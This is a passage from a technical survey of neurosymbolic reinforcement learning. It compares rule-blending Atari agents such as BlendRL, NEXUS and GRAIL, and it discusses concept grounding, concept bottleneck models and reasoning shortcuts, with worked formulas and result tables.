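The entropy is 0.69 when the two policies have equal control, 0.33 at $\beta = 0.9$, and 0 when one policy has all the control. The bonus keeps both policies in use, but it also favours mixing them within each decision, which makes it harder to say which one an action came from. An agent that used both policies but gave one of them full control in each state would have zero entropy throughout and earn no bonus.

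At least the readable blending module did not reduce performance. Agents with blending rules averaged 186 in Kangaroo and 39.9 in Seaquest, against 91.6 and 17.8 for agents with a neural blending module. (These returns are on a different scale from the game scores below.)

### What BlendRL scored

DQN in this table is a standard neural method that learns to estimate the value of each action.

| Game | PPO | DQN | NUDGE | BlendRL |
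|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,696 | 3,058 | 12,619 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 2,794 | 64 | 4,204 |
| Donkey Kong | 2,080 | 253 | 122 | 3,541 |

BlendRL scored highest in every game, but Shindo and colleagues modified two of them. They made Kangaroo and Donkey Kong repeat the first stage and start the player at random positions, and they removed the falling coconuts from Kangaroo.

The reported figure of 94.7% of human performance for BlendRL in Seaquest is almost certainly wrong. The calculation uses a human score of 4,425. The score table in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) has the same scores for random play and DQN, but its human score is 40,425.8, so the smaller number seems to be missing a digit. With the larger number, BlendRL reaches about 9.9% of human performance. The comparison with the other agents is unaffected.

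Shindo and colleagues also tested the trained agents after removing the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong. The PPO agents scored 0 in all three games. BlendRL still earned rewards, averaging 187, 113 and 263, although its results varied a lot between runs. But BlendRL can score highly without pursuing the game's main goal. *GRAIL* retrained it on the full version of Seaquest and found that it had the highest return of any agent but never completed a rescue of six divers.

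### What share of an action the rules explain

Suppose the network gives "up" a probability of 0.2 and the rules give it 0.9. With $\beta = 0.3$, the blended probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69. The rules supply 0.63 of this, or 91%, so "up, because the oxygen is low" explains the choice between actions almost completely. With $\beta = 0.9$, the blended probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. The rules supply 0.09 of this, or 33%, so the same explanation would leave out the network's larger contribution.

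These percentages are the probabilities that each policy produced the action. Drawing an action from the blend is equivalent to picking one of the two policies at random, the network with probability $\beta$, and then drawing from that policy alone. If the submarine went up, there is a 91% probability that the agent had picked the rules. An agent that actually worked in these two steps would behave identically, and it could record which policy it used, so its trace would show a single source for every action.

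$\beta$ alone does not show how much the rules explain. If $\beta$ stays at 0.3 and the network gives "fire" a probability of 0.6 while the rules give it 0.02, the blended probability is 0.194, of which the rules supply only 7%. If the agent then fires, a trace through the rules explains almost nothing, even though the rules had 70% of the control.

Shindo and colleagues also found that when the neural network was in control, their rule-based explanations still looked convincing but could miss the most important object, such as a monkey right next to the kangaroo. The network's heat maps did highlight such objects, though they were noisy. Anyone who shows users the rule trace should therefore also show how much control the rules had.

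Research on hybrid classifiers has measured a similar share over many decisions. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes classifiers that send some cases to an interpretable model and the rest to a black box, and defines transparency as the percentage of cases the interpretable model handles. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) uses the same ratio to study the trade-off between accuracy and transparency. For BlendRL, one could average the rules' share over all actions in an episode.

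Such an average could mislead because it counts every step equally. BlendRL's network takes over when enemies are close, so the rules could explain 90% of the steps but very few of those that led to the player losing a life. The share explained by the rules can also fall as the agent improves with training. In Seaquest, BlendRL relied mainly on its rules at first, then shifted towards its network as it survived long enough to meet more enemies.

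### Rules that choose a skill

NEXUS, the agent that Emunds and colleagues propose, chooses individual moves with neural networks rather than rules. It has a few skills, each a separate network, and a meta-policy that picks one of them at every step. In Seaquest, the skills are surfacing, fighting enemies and rescuing divers. Each network learns a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward for taking each action in the current state, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

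The skills differ because each has its own reward function. For example, GPT-4o's first draft for Kangaroo gave the climbing skill a reward of 0.1 whenever the player moved up. All the networks learn from the same recorded play, including steps when another skill was in control.

Emunds and colleagues compare three meta-policies. The neural one learns a Q-function over skills from the game's own score and picks the skill with the highest value. The symbolic one is a fixed set of rules, which for Seaquest amounts to this:

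```
if oxygen is low or all divers are collected:  surface
else if an enemy is close:                     fight enemies
else if a diver is available:                  rescue divers
else:                                          fight enemies
```

In the mixed version, the rules determine which skills are allowed and a learned Q-function picks among them. Fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed when a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed when oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard. Because fighting is always allowed, the rules cannot force the submarine to surface.

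In the mixed version, the rules left only one option in roughly a quarter to a third of the steps, and the Q-function chose in the rest. This estimate follows from how often the agent used the rescue and surfacing skills. It used the rescue skill in about 20% of all steps, which was 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it, so rescuing must have been allowed in about two thirds of the steps. It used the surfacing skill in 7% of all steps, or 70% of those where it was allowed, so surfacing must have been allowed in about a tenth. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the Q-function's choices with random picks among the allowed skills, performance dropped notably.

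To measure readability, they counted rules, conditions and the average number of conditions someone has to check per decision:

| Seaquest policy | Rules | Predicates | Checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The difference is large, but the numbers do not measure the same thing. NUDGE's rules choose an action, while the NEXUS rules choose only a skill, and the count omits the network that then chooses the action. The figure for the mixed version also omits the Q-function that usually makes the final choice. But the figure for NUDGE is probably too low, because it is based on a reader going down the list and stopping at the first rule that applies, whereas NUDGE evaluates all its rules and combines them by weight.

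Emunds and colleagues judged the agents by score and by the goals in the game manuals. The table below gives the average number of divers collected in Seaquest and the average progress through the level in Kangaroo. Kangaroo values above 100% presumably mean that the agent finished the level and started again. PQN is a faster relative of DQN, on which NEXUS is built.

| Agent | Seaquest | Seaquest, no enemies | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no threats |
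|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.7 | 4.7 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

The neural version of NEXUS did better than PPO and PQN, so separate skills help even without rules. The rules made the biggest difference in Seaquest without enemies, where the symbolic version collected 41 divers and the neural one 6.7. The mixed version collected only 15.3, perhaps because its Q-function could still select fighting when there were no enemies. But rules did not guarantee robustness. In Kangaroo, the symbolic version's progress fell from 84% to 52% after the researchers removed the threats, which should have made the game easier.

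BlendRL did better than every version of NEXUS on all four measures, although its results in Seaquest varied widely between runs (55.6 ± 43.0 divers without enemies). Emunds and colleagues attribute BlendRL's and NUDGE's strong results on the simplified games largely to detailed hand-written logic, which takes much more work to produce. Their explanation seems fair, but NEXUS also needed manual work. GPT-4o drafted its reward functions and rules from the game manual, and the researchers then set thresholds, reordered priorities and rebalanced rewards. They derived the rules for the mixed version by hand.

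Emunds and colleagues limit their claims about what NEXUS explains. In the symbolic version, one rule accounts for each choice of skill, and the reward function shows what the skill was meant to learn. Neither shows how the network carries out the skill or whether it learned what the designer intended. The researchers also gave the agent its list of objects directly instead of extracting it from images, and they did not test whether people understand NEXUS agents better.

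### Rules that only guide training

Rules can also help a network learn without having lasting control. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) adds them to DQN, which normally takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. Training starts with a high $\varepsilon$ and gradually lowers it. One test environment is DoorKey, a grid in which the agent must find a key of the right colour, unlock a door and reach a goal. The rules for DoorKey come from earlier work on a five-by-five grid with one key. One rule recommends picking up a key if it matches the door and the agent is carrying nothing.

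When the agent explores, a recommended action gets a weight of $\rho$ and every other action gets $1-\rho$. With $\rho = 0.8$ and one recommendation among five actions, the agent picks the recommended action half the time instead of a fifth of the time. When the agent uses what it has learned, it multiplies each Q-value by $1 + \varepsilon w$, where $w$ is the action's weight. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factors are 1.8 and 1.2, so the agent picks the recommended action if its Q-value is more than two thirds of the best alternative's. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the Q-value must be more than about 85% of the best alternative's. This method suits tasks that reward success and have no penalties, because it only works for positive Q-values. Multiplying a negative Q-value by a larger factor would lower it further, making the agent less likely to pick the recommended action.

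On eight-by-eight grids with two or four keys, the agent with rules earned more than twice the return of plain DQN, and the rules added at most about 5% to the training time. On a 16-by-16 grid with one or two keys, only the agent with rules achieved an acceptable return. Relying too heavily on the rules ($\rho$ near 1) made the results worse, as one would expect of rules from a much smaller puzzle.

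Veronese and colleagues say that their method enhances interpretability, but their experiments measure only returns and running time. In DoorKey, $\varepsilon$ stops falling at 0.3, so the rules still have some influence at the end of training. One could find out how much by removing the factors and checking whether the agent's choice changes. If it does, the rule is part of the reason for the action. Otherwise, the network would have chosen the same action without the rule, and citing the rule would give a plausible reason instead of the actual one.

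In a follow-up with PPO, the rules' remaining influence faded to zero in the main experiments, so the finished agent is an ordinary neural network. Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, write that the agent "progressively ignores the symbolic policy", which they see as protection against bad rules. They tried two forms of influence. One temporarily raises the probability of recommended actions, and the other adds a term to the training objective that draws the network towards the rules. The first was the only method to get close to the best possible return on a 16-by-16 DoorKey grid with four keys. The second learned more slowly but ended with the highest returns on the harder tasks in OfficeWorld, where an agent fetches coffee and mail or patrols rooms.

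*Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* shows that rules used in pretraining can greatly change an agent's behaviour without explaining it later. Its agent, H²RL, first trains a network alongside a rule-based manager that chooses among ready-made skills. It then discards the manager and trains the network further by ordinary trial and error. The final network averaged 131,842 points in Kangaroo and 216,793 in Donkey Kong, far above standard neural agents and earlier agents with rules, such as BlendRL. Other networks that had learned from the manager came closer, with up to 114,665 in Kangaroo and 183,645 in Donkey Kong. In Seaquest, pretraining brought no clear gain.

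Plain PPO averaged 14,592 points in Kangaroo without ever reaching the second floor, while a DQN agent that had learned from the manager's play reached the fourth floor in every test. The rules explain well why the trained agent climbs at all. But if it steps off a ladder halfway up, they cannot explain that step, because they were not used to choose it. Someone could check how often the network's actions match the rules, but the rules would then be only a post hoc explanation.

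## Learning what the agent's concepts refer to

Every rule in these agents depends on concepts such as "the oxygen is low" or "a monkey is close". In most experiments so far, people supplied a list of the objects on the screen and a formula for evaluating each concept. An agent that has only pixels must first find the objects and then work out which concepts are true of them. It can learn this second step from human labels, from correct final answers combined with a known rule, from reward, or from the knowledge in a pretrained language model. These sources require very different amounts of human work, and none guarantees that a concept means what its name suggests.

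### Finding the objects

Agents that play Atari games by rules usually read objects from the game's memory rather than detecting them in the picture. They use software that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) introduced in *OCAtari*. The console has 128 bytes of memory, and some of them encode where things are, though not always as plain coordinates. In Kangaroo, for example, the player's vertical position is stored as a category number. To decode the bytes, the researchers let agents play while a slower program picked out objects by colour, and looked for bytes that changed along with the objects' positions. They also altered bytes one at a time and watched how the screen changed. The software returns the category, position, size and colour of each object.

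Over seven games, this method reached an F1 score of 94%, against 31% and 77% for two neural networks that find objects in images. The F1 score penalizes both missed objects and false detections. One of the networks did slightly better in Ms. Pac-Man, where the ghosts blink. A ghost stays in memory while it is invisible, so the software still lists it, which counts as a false detection. An agent using this list has information that a person watching the screen lacks, and its decision trace could cite an invisible ghost. The list also leaves out the background, including the maze walls, so no rule can refer to them.

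Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, went further and rewrote more than 45 Atari games to output a list of the objects on the screen. On a single graphics processor, 100 million steps of training take under 17 minutes with object lists and just under an hour with pixels. This speed gives researchers another reason to leave out perception, but a robot in a kitchen cannot get a list of objects from game memory.

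Pretrained vision models are the obvious substitute. In *SegDAC* (2025), a detector takes a short list of words, such as "robot" and "cube", and draws a box around anything that matches. A second model then outlines the object in each box without using the words, so a wrong name does not spoil the outline. A wrong name would matter more in a logical rule, because a condition like `is_cube(X)` depends on the name.

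General vision-language models can also list objects. *See, Symbolize, Act* (Baghel and Chopra, 2026) tested three of them on frames from Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Claude 4 Sonnet reached an F1 score of 71.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.9% and GPT-4o 12.4%. The frames were deliberately hard and the models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Enlarging the frames roughly doubled Claude's score, although it added no information.

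How the errors affected play is probably the more lasting result. In Space Invaders, all three models scored between 170 and 185 when they received the picture and a perfect object list. When they used lists they had made themselves, Claude improved from 80 to 150, but GPT-4o fell from 130 to 65 and Gemini from 95 to 80. Baghel and Chopra ran each condition only twice, but a list with enough errors seems to lead to worse play than no list.

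### Choosing a concept and recognizing it

Once an agent has its objects, someone still has to decide which concepts it should use and how it should recognize those concepts. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) call these decisions semantics and grounding, respectively. They surveyed more than 100 papers and found that earlier work had rarely distinguished them.

A designer can choose a good word for a concept and still give the agent a useless definition of it, because the right definition depends on the game. *GRAIL* compares the use of "left of" in three games. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" has to mean "to the left and on the same platform", because the player can't walk to a ladder on another floor. In Seaquest, the submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, "left of" refers to the skier's position relative to the midpoint between two flags.

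### Human labels

A concept bottleneck model learns its concepts from examples that people have labelled. A neural network turns an input into concept values, and a second part, usually a simple linear formula, computes the output from those values alone. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a model wrongly classifies a photo as a bedroom because it gives "bed" a value of 0.8. When a user sets that value to 0, the model changes its answer to "living room" without retraining.

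The labels are expensive because labelling 10,000 images for 20 concepts takes 200,000 human judgements, and in medicine the labellers may have to be doctors. But they let the designer measure how often the model gets each concept right on labelled images it has not seen, which is the most direct check available. High accuracy still doesn't prove that the model recognizes the right thing. If most outdoor photos contain grass, a model can do well on "outdoors" by detecting grass.

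Concept values can also carry information that their names do not suggest, a problem known as leakage. If both parts of the model are trained together, the network can learn to output 0.81 for "indoors" in kitchens and 0.83 in bedrooms, and the second part can learn to use the difference. A person who sees both values rounded to 0.8 would miss it. Training the second part separately on the true concept labels reduces the problem, as does restricting concept values to true or false.

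*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) finds that some recent models bypass their concepts entirely, and attributes this to a "linearity problem". If the concept values are a linear function of the network's internal features, and the output is a linear function of the concept values, the two steps amount to one linear step from features to output. With enough concepts, almost any set of concept names would allow the same predictions.

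Knab and colleagues point out that a concept value of 0 is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the concept is definitely false, that there is little evidence for it, or that the model has no information. In Seaquest, a 0 for "the oxygen is low" could mean that the tank is full or that the detector missed the oxygen bar, and a rule would treat both cases alike.

Most of this research is about classifying images rather than choosing actions, but *CDE* (2025) describes several exceptions. Concept Policy Models use the bottleneck in teams of agents. SCoBots compute relations between objects and let human experts remove the unnecessary ones. LICORICE reduces the number of labels people have to provide, and can get them from a vision-language model instead.

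### Labels from pretrained models

Label-free concept bottleneck models need no human labels for their concepts. A language model typically generates a list of concepts for the task, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores each image for each concept. CLIP is trained to turn images and text into vectors so that matching pairs are close together. The concept value can be the similarity between the image's vector and the vector for a phrase like "a wooden table".

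*ConceptTree* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that handle objects. A language model lists the concepts, and a vision-language model such as GPT-5.1 answers yes or no for each concept in every recorded observation. A smaller model then learns from these answers. People don't have to label the concepts, but the method still needs recordings that show which skill an expert used at each moment.

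The agent inherits the pretrained model's mistakes. Nobody can tell how many there are without human labels, though a small sample would be enough to estimate the number. Marra and colleagues warn that such models pass on semantic mismatches along with their useful knowledge. Knab and colleagues note that this approach may only replace the strong assumption that labels exist with another, that a suitable pretrained model exists. *CDE* uses the vision-language model's output only as a noisy training signal, so that the policy does not depend on it directly.

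A network can also find recurring patterns in the data first, with people or language models naming them afterwards. This needs no labels or list of concepts at the start, but it often produces hundreds or thousands of patterns, too many for a person to inspect.

### Correct answers and a known rule

Sometimes there are no labels for the concepts, but the correct final answer is known, and so is the rule that connects the concepts to it. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, can learn concepts from this information. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the method with a car that has to decide from a dashcam image whether to stop. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of an answer is

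$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c, K)\; p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $y$ is the answer, "stop" or "go". Each $c$ assigns true or false to every concept, for example "red light, no pedestrian". The neural network supplies $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of that assignment given the image. $K$ is the known rule, "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise go". Because this rule always determines the answer, $p(y \mid c, K)$ is 1 if the assignment leads to $y$ and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of all the assignments that lead to $y$.

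Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and treats the two as independent. A red light alone then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, both together have 0.18, and a pedestrian alone has 0.02. All three cases lead to "stop", so the probability of "stop" is their sum, 0.92.

Training makes the correct answer more probable by pushing the network's concept probabilities towards their values given that answer. If the answer is "stop", the probability of a red light rises from 0.9 to 0.9/0.92, or about 0.98, and that of a pedestrian rises from 0.2 to about 0.22. The update mostly strengthens the network's existing predictions, and it is the same whether the image really shows a red light or a pedestrian. The answer "go" is much more informative, because it means there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian.

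This method needs only one label per image, however many concepts there are, and someone who can write a correct rule. The rule can also cover a sequence of observations, as in agents that learn concepts from temporal rules. The method guarantees that the answer follows from the concepts according to the rule, but not that the concepts are right. For example, a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights would still stop every time. Marra and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a network is given images of three handwritten digits and only the rule that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule perfectly by classifying every digit as 0.

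Some related methods use the rule only during training. The semantic loss, for instance, penalizes the network when its concepts and answer contradict the rule. The trained network then predicts the answer directly. This is faster, but its answers can break the rule, and citing the rule as the reason for an answer would be a post hoc explanation.

### Learning "left of" from reward

A game-playing agent usually has no labels for the correct action either, only rewards. *GRAIL*, from April 2026, tests whether that is enough for an agent to learn its concepts, and whether a language model can help. It starts from BlendRL and replaces the handwritten valuation functions for spatial relations with small neural networks. For the player at $(x_1, y_1)$ and another object at $(x_2, y_2)$, the degree of truth is

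$$v\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{W},\ \frac{y_1-y_2}{H}\right)$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the screen. Each function thus receives only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical distance between the objects. It has about 2,300 adjustable weights.

Reward trains these functions through the rules that use them. For example, if the rule is "go right if the player is left of a ladder" and going right from a certain position leads to high reward, training raises the truth value of `left_of` at that position. With reward alone, `left_of` therefore tends to mean "a place from which going right earns reward". In many positions that is the same as being left of the ladder, but reward doesn't guarantee that the two meanings match.

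To keep each concept's meaning closer to its name, the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o to write a short Python function for each relation. An invented example is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-20\,d)$, where $d$ is how far the player is to the right of the object, in screen widths, and is negative when the player is to the left. The function gives 0.98 when the player is a fifth of the screen to the left of the object and 0.5 when the player is directly above or below it, and it ignores height.

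During training, GRAIL compares the learned function $v$ with the language model's function $g$ on a grid of 49 by 49 distances. At each point, the disagreement is the binary cross-entropy

$$-\big[g \log v + (1-g)\log(1-v)\big]$$

If $g$ is 1, this comes to 0.11 for $v = 0.9$ and 2.30 for $v = 0.1$. The average over all points and all relations is the alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}}$, which GRAIL adds to BlendRL's own training objective:

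$$L = L_{\text{BlendRL}} + \left(1 - \kappa\,\frac{t}{T}\right)\lambda\, L_{\text{align}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the alignment, $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the total number of steps. $\kappa$ controls the annealing, the gradual weakening of the alignment. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the alignment loss has a weight of 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end. With $\kappa = 0$, the weight stays at 0.3 throughout.

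### Two stages of training

The agent can evaluate whether a rule is useful only after learning what the rule's concepts mean, but it learns those meanings only by using the rules. GRAIL avoids this circularity by training in two stages.

In the first stage, which lasts 10 million steps, the neural policy is off, the rules have fixed weights and the game has no enemies. The agent earns rewards only for major achievements, such as reaching the child in Kangaroo or rescuing six divers in Seaquest. In the second stage, the enemies return and the concepts are frozen, while the neural policy and the blending module learn from scratch for another 60 million steps. Freezing the concepts prevents the agent from distorting them to collect quick rewards, but they also can't adapt to the full game.

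GRAIL needs no concept labels and only one prompt template per game, but it does need a simplified version of the game, and someone has to choose the alignment strength. It is also given the list of predicates, the rules and the objects. A language model wrote the rules, and the agent read the objects from the game's memory.

### Results in the simplified games

These are the average returns after the first stage:

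| Source of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None (neural PPO agent) | 1,045 | 453 |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GPT-4o's code, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's code, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's code | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude's code | 3,625 | 981 |
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 |

In Kangaroo, neither reward nor the language models' definitions worked well alone, but combining them came close to the experts' definitions. The researchers tried four alignment strengths and reported the best one, which makes GRAIL look slightly better than it is but can't explain so large a gap.

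The case for alignment is much weaker in Seaquest, where training on reward alone did about as well as using the experts' concepts and better than GRAIL with GPT-4o's code. In Skiing, GRAIL with Claude's code had the best score of any agent (−5,021, where higher is better), but GPT-4o's code did slightly better unchanged (−5,171) than after GRAIL refined it (−5,253). Learning the concepts seems to help most when a game's layout gives ordinary words an unusual meaning, as the platforms do in Kangaroo.

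### Why moving away from the usual meaning helped

*GRAIL* also tracked the alignment loss during training in Kangaroo. The agent reached more goals as its concepts moved further from the language model's definitions, at both alignment strengths tested (0.3 and 1.0). Annealing made learning faster and the choice of strength less important.

The agent had to correct the language models' definitions of "left of the ladder." Claude's definition covered almost the whole height of the screen but cut off at a certain horizontal distance from the ladder, so a player on the wrong floor could count as left of the ladder, while a player further away on the correct floor might not. GPT-4o's definition covered nearly the full width of each floor, but its vertical range was too narrow. The agent learned a horizontal band along the ladder's own platform, close to what the experts had written.

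In Skiing, the learned concept "left of the flag" is true in a diagonal region above each flag, where the skier still has time to steer. It has come to mean something like "to the left of a flag that is coming up".

Reward trains `left_of` to be true wherever going right helps, so the concept takes in more of the game's layout and timing. This improves the agent's play but makes the concept's name less accurate. A skier level with a flag and to its left is left of it in plain English, but the agent's `left_of` may be false there. The explanation "I went right because I was left of the flag" would then be faithful to the computation but mislead a listener who takes the words literally.

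### Results in the full games

With enemies back in the game and the neural policy switched on, the agent with the highest return no longer completed the most goals. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's code had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per episode, while BlendRL, with the experts' concepts, reached the child 3.48 times. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but completed no six-diver rescues, while GRAIL with GPT-4o's code averaged 1.05 per episode. GRAIL had completed more than 20 per episode without enemies.

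The two agents differ mainly in their concepts, so the concepts probably affected which goals they pursued. But each agent was trained only three times, and the neural policy also chose some of the actions, so a high return in the full game is weak evidence that the concepts are good.

Experts can also define concepts badly. In Seaquest, the handwritten function for "close to an enemy" gave nearly the same value wherever the enemy was. GRAIL's version was true over a wide horizontal area, which makes sense because enemies enter from the sides. It is unclear how the agent learned this, since the first stage had no enemies and the second kept the first stage's concepts frozen. Perhaps the blending module learned its own version in the second stage.

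### Concepts that came out wrong

Some of GRAIL's concepts were wrong, even in agents with reasonable returns. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" was sometimes true near a different ladder on another platform, and "right of the ladder" had the same fault. "On the ladder" tended to be true near the top platform even when the ladder was further down. The researchers suspect that the large reward for reaching the top caused this. Such errors typically appeared when the alignment was too weak, but strong alignment that never fades can hold the agent to a generic definition that doesn't suit the game. The researchers did not test what happens when the language model's definition starts out badly wrong.

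The researchers found these errors by plotting the concepts as heat maps. Each function takes only two numbers, so a single heat map shows its value for every position of the player relative to the ladder, and a person can spot a misplaced patch without understanding the network's weights. This would be harder with more complicated concepts. A relation between three objects, such as "the diver is between the submarine and the shark", would take four numbers, and no single heat map can show all the combinations.

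## Correct behaviour built on wrong concepts

Some of GRAIL's concepts were true in the wrong places even though the agent played reasonably well. A system that has learned a reasoning shortcut can even be right every time although its concepts are wrong. This can happen when a network learns its concepts from correct final answers and a known rule, because training then corrects a concept only if it leads to a wrong answer. Most research on the problem covers predictors, which answer a question about one input, rather than agents that act over time. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed it systematically in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and found it hard to deal with.

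### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights and learns only from images labelled with the correct action. Suppose the network's "red light" output responds to both pedestrians and red lights, while its "pedestrian" output never activates. The car still stops whenever it should, but when it stops for someone crossing at a green light, its decision trace cites a red light. This explanation is faithful to the computation, because the "red light" output did trigger the rule, but it gives the wrong description of what was on the road.

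The mistake becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the concepts with a new rule. An ambulance, for example, may cross a red light in an emergency as long as nobody is in the way. If a person were in the way, the same network would report a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance would drive on towards them. A formal proof that the ambulance always stops for a "pedestrian" would not help, because it would only cover cases where the network outputs that label.

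### Counting the mappings

With two concepts there are four possible situations, and these are the correct actions:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Ordinary driving | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | go | go |
| no | yes | stop | go |
| yes | no | stop | stop |
| yes | yes | stop | stop |

A mapping specifies how the network labels each real situation. In ordinary driving, the network has to label an empty street correctly, because no other situation leads to "go". It can label each of the other three situations as any of the three that lead to "stop". That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that always produce the right action, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts.

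Now suppose the same network must also serve the emergency task, and the car receives the emergency signal from outside. Each reported situation must then lead to the right action in both columns. Only the empty street gives "go, go", and only a red light without a pedestrian gives "stop, go", so the network must report these two correctly. The last two rows both give "stop, stop", so the network can still report each of them as itself or as the other. This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 mappings, 3 of them unintended.

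All three unintended mappings label pedestrians correctly. They differ from the intended mapping only when a pedestrian is present, in which case one always labels the light red, one never does, and one always gets it wrong. Neither task depends on the light's label in these cases, but an explanation could still mention a red light that isn't there.

Both counts assume that every combination occurs in training. If no ordinary training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can map that situation to any of the four combinations, and the 27 mappings become 36. The number of mappings also grows very quickly with the number of concepts. If $M$ combinations lead to the same answer, there are $M^M$ ways to map them to one another. If we add a "green light" concept and a rule that the car goes only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, seven of the eight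 combinations mean "stop", which allows $7^7$ = 823,543 mappings.

### Adding digits

Suppose a network reads one handwritten digit at a time and learns from two labelled sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could get both sums right by reading every image correctly, but also by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 mappings fit the data. Marconato and colleagues add two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, which leave only the correct mapping. The network must read 5 as 5 to get 5 + 5 = 10 right, which determines how it reads 4 and 3, and its reading of 3 determines its reading of 2.

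In an example from Marra and colleagues, a network can satisfy the rule that two digits add up to a third by calling every image 0. More data of the same kind cannot rule this mapping out. If every valid sum occurs, the only other mapping that fits is the correct one, because the network must give 9 nine times the value it gives 1, and since no digit is larger than 9, the value for 1 has to be 0 or 1. One image labelled "1" would then be enough to decide between the two mappings, provided the network gives every image of a 1 the same value.

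### Why correct answers do not determine the concepts

Let $f$ be the network, which turns an input $x$ into concepts, and $\beta$ the rule, which turns concepts into an answer. Training only compares $\beta(f(x))$ with the correct answer. If two combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, a network that confuses them can score exactly as well as the intended one. The intended network is then non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not single it out. The number of shortcuts is

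$$\sum_{\alpha \in A}\ \prod_{g \in G} \mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\big] \;-\; 1$$

Here $\alpha$ is a mapping from real to reported combinations, $A$ contains the mappings that the network can learn, and $G$ contains the combinations that occur in training. The bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only for mappings that always give the right answer. Subtracting 1 removes the intended mapping.

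Marconato and colleagues derive four root causes from this formula:

- The knowledge, $\beta$, may give several combinations the same answer. "Pedestrian or red light" does, but a rule that returns a different number for each combination would allow no shortcuts.
- The data, $G$, may leave out combinations that would expose a wrong mapping.
- The loss may test nothing except the final answer. Extra terms in the training objective can rule out some of the mappings that pass this test.
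- The model class, $A$, may be so flexible that the network can learn almost any mapping.

The formula counts only deterministic mappings, which give each situation a single interpretation. A network can also split its probability between interpretations, for instance equally between "pedestrian" and "red light". For DeepProbLog and similar systems, every shortcut that splits probability is a mixture of deterministic ones, so a count of zero rules out both kinds. All the standard neurosymbolic predictors have the same deterministic shortcuts, so switching from one predictor to another does not remove them.

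### Extracting each concept separately

Restricting the model class can eliminate many shortcuts. For example, suppose a network learns to read two handwritten bits from a label indicating whether they differ. If it processes both bits together, 16 mappings produce perfect labels, and 15 of them are unintended. If it reads each bit separately, the only remaining shortcut is swapping 0 and 1.

In the driving example, extracting each concept separately leaves only the intended mapping. If the "pedestrian" output depends only on whether a pedestrian is present, and the "red light" output only on the light, then a scene with only a pedestrian forces the "pedestrian" output to respond. However, each part of the network needs an input that excludes the other object. On real street images, somebody has to supply bounding boxes or run an object detector, which makes its own mistakes. Either step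 already includes a good part of the work of finding pedestrians.

In 2023, Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth proved when correct answers are enough to teach the concepts to a network that applies the same classifier to each of $k$ objects. The rule must give different answers for any two different inputs that each repeat a single value. Addition meets this condition because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but the two-bit task does not, because 0 and 0 get the same label as 1 and 1. When the condition fails, a network can answer every input correctly and get every concept wrong.

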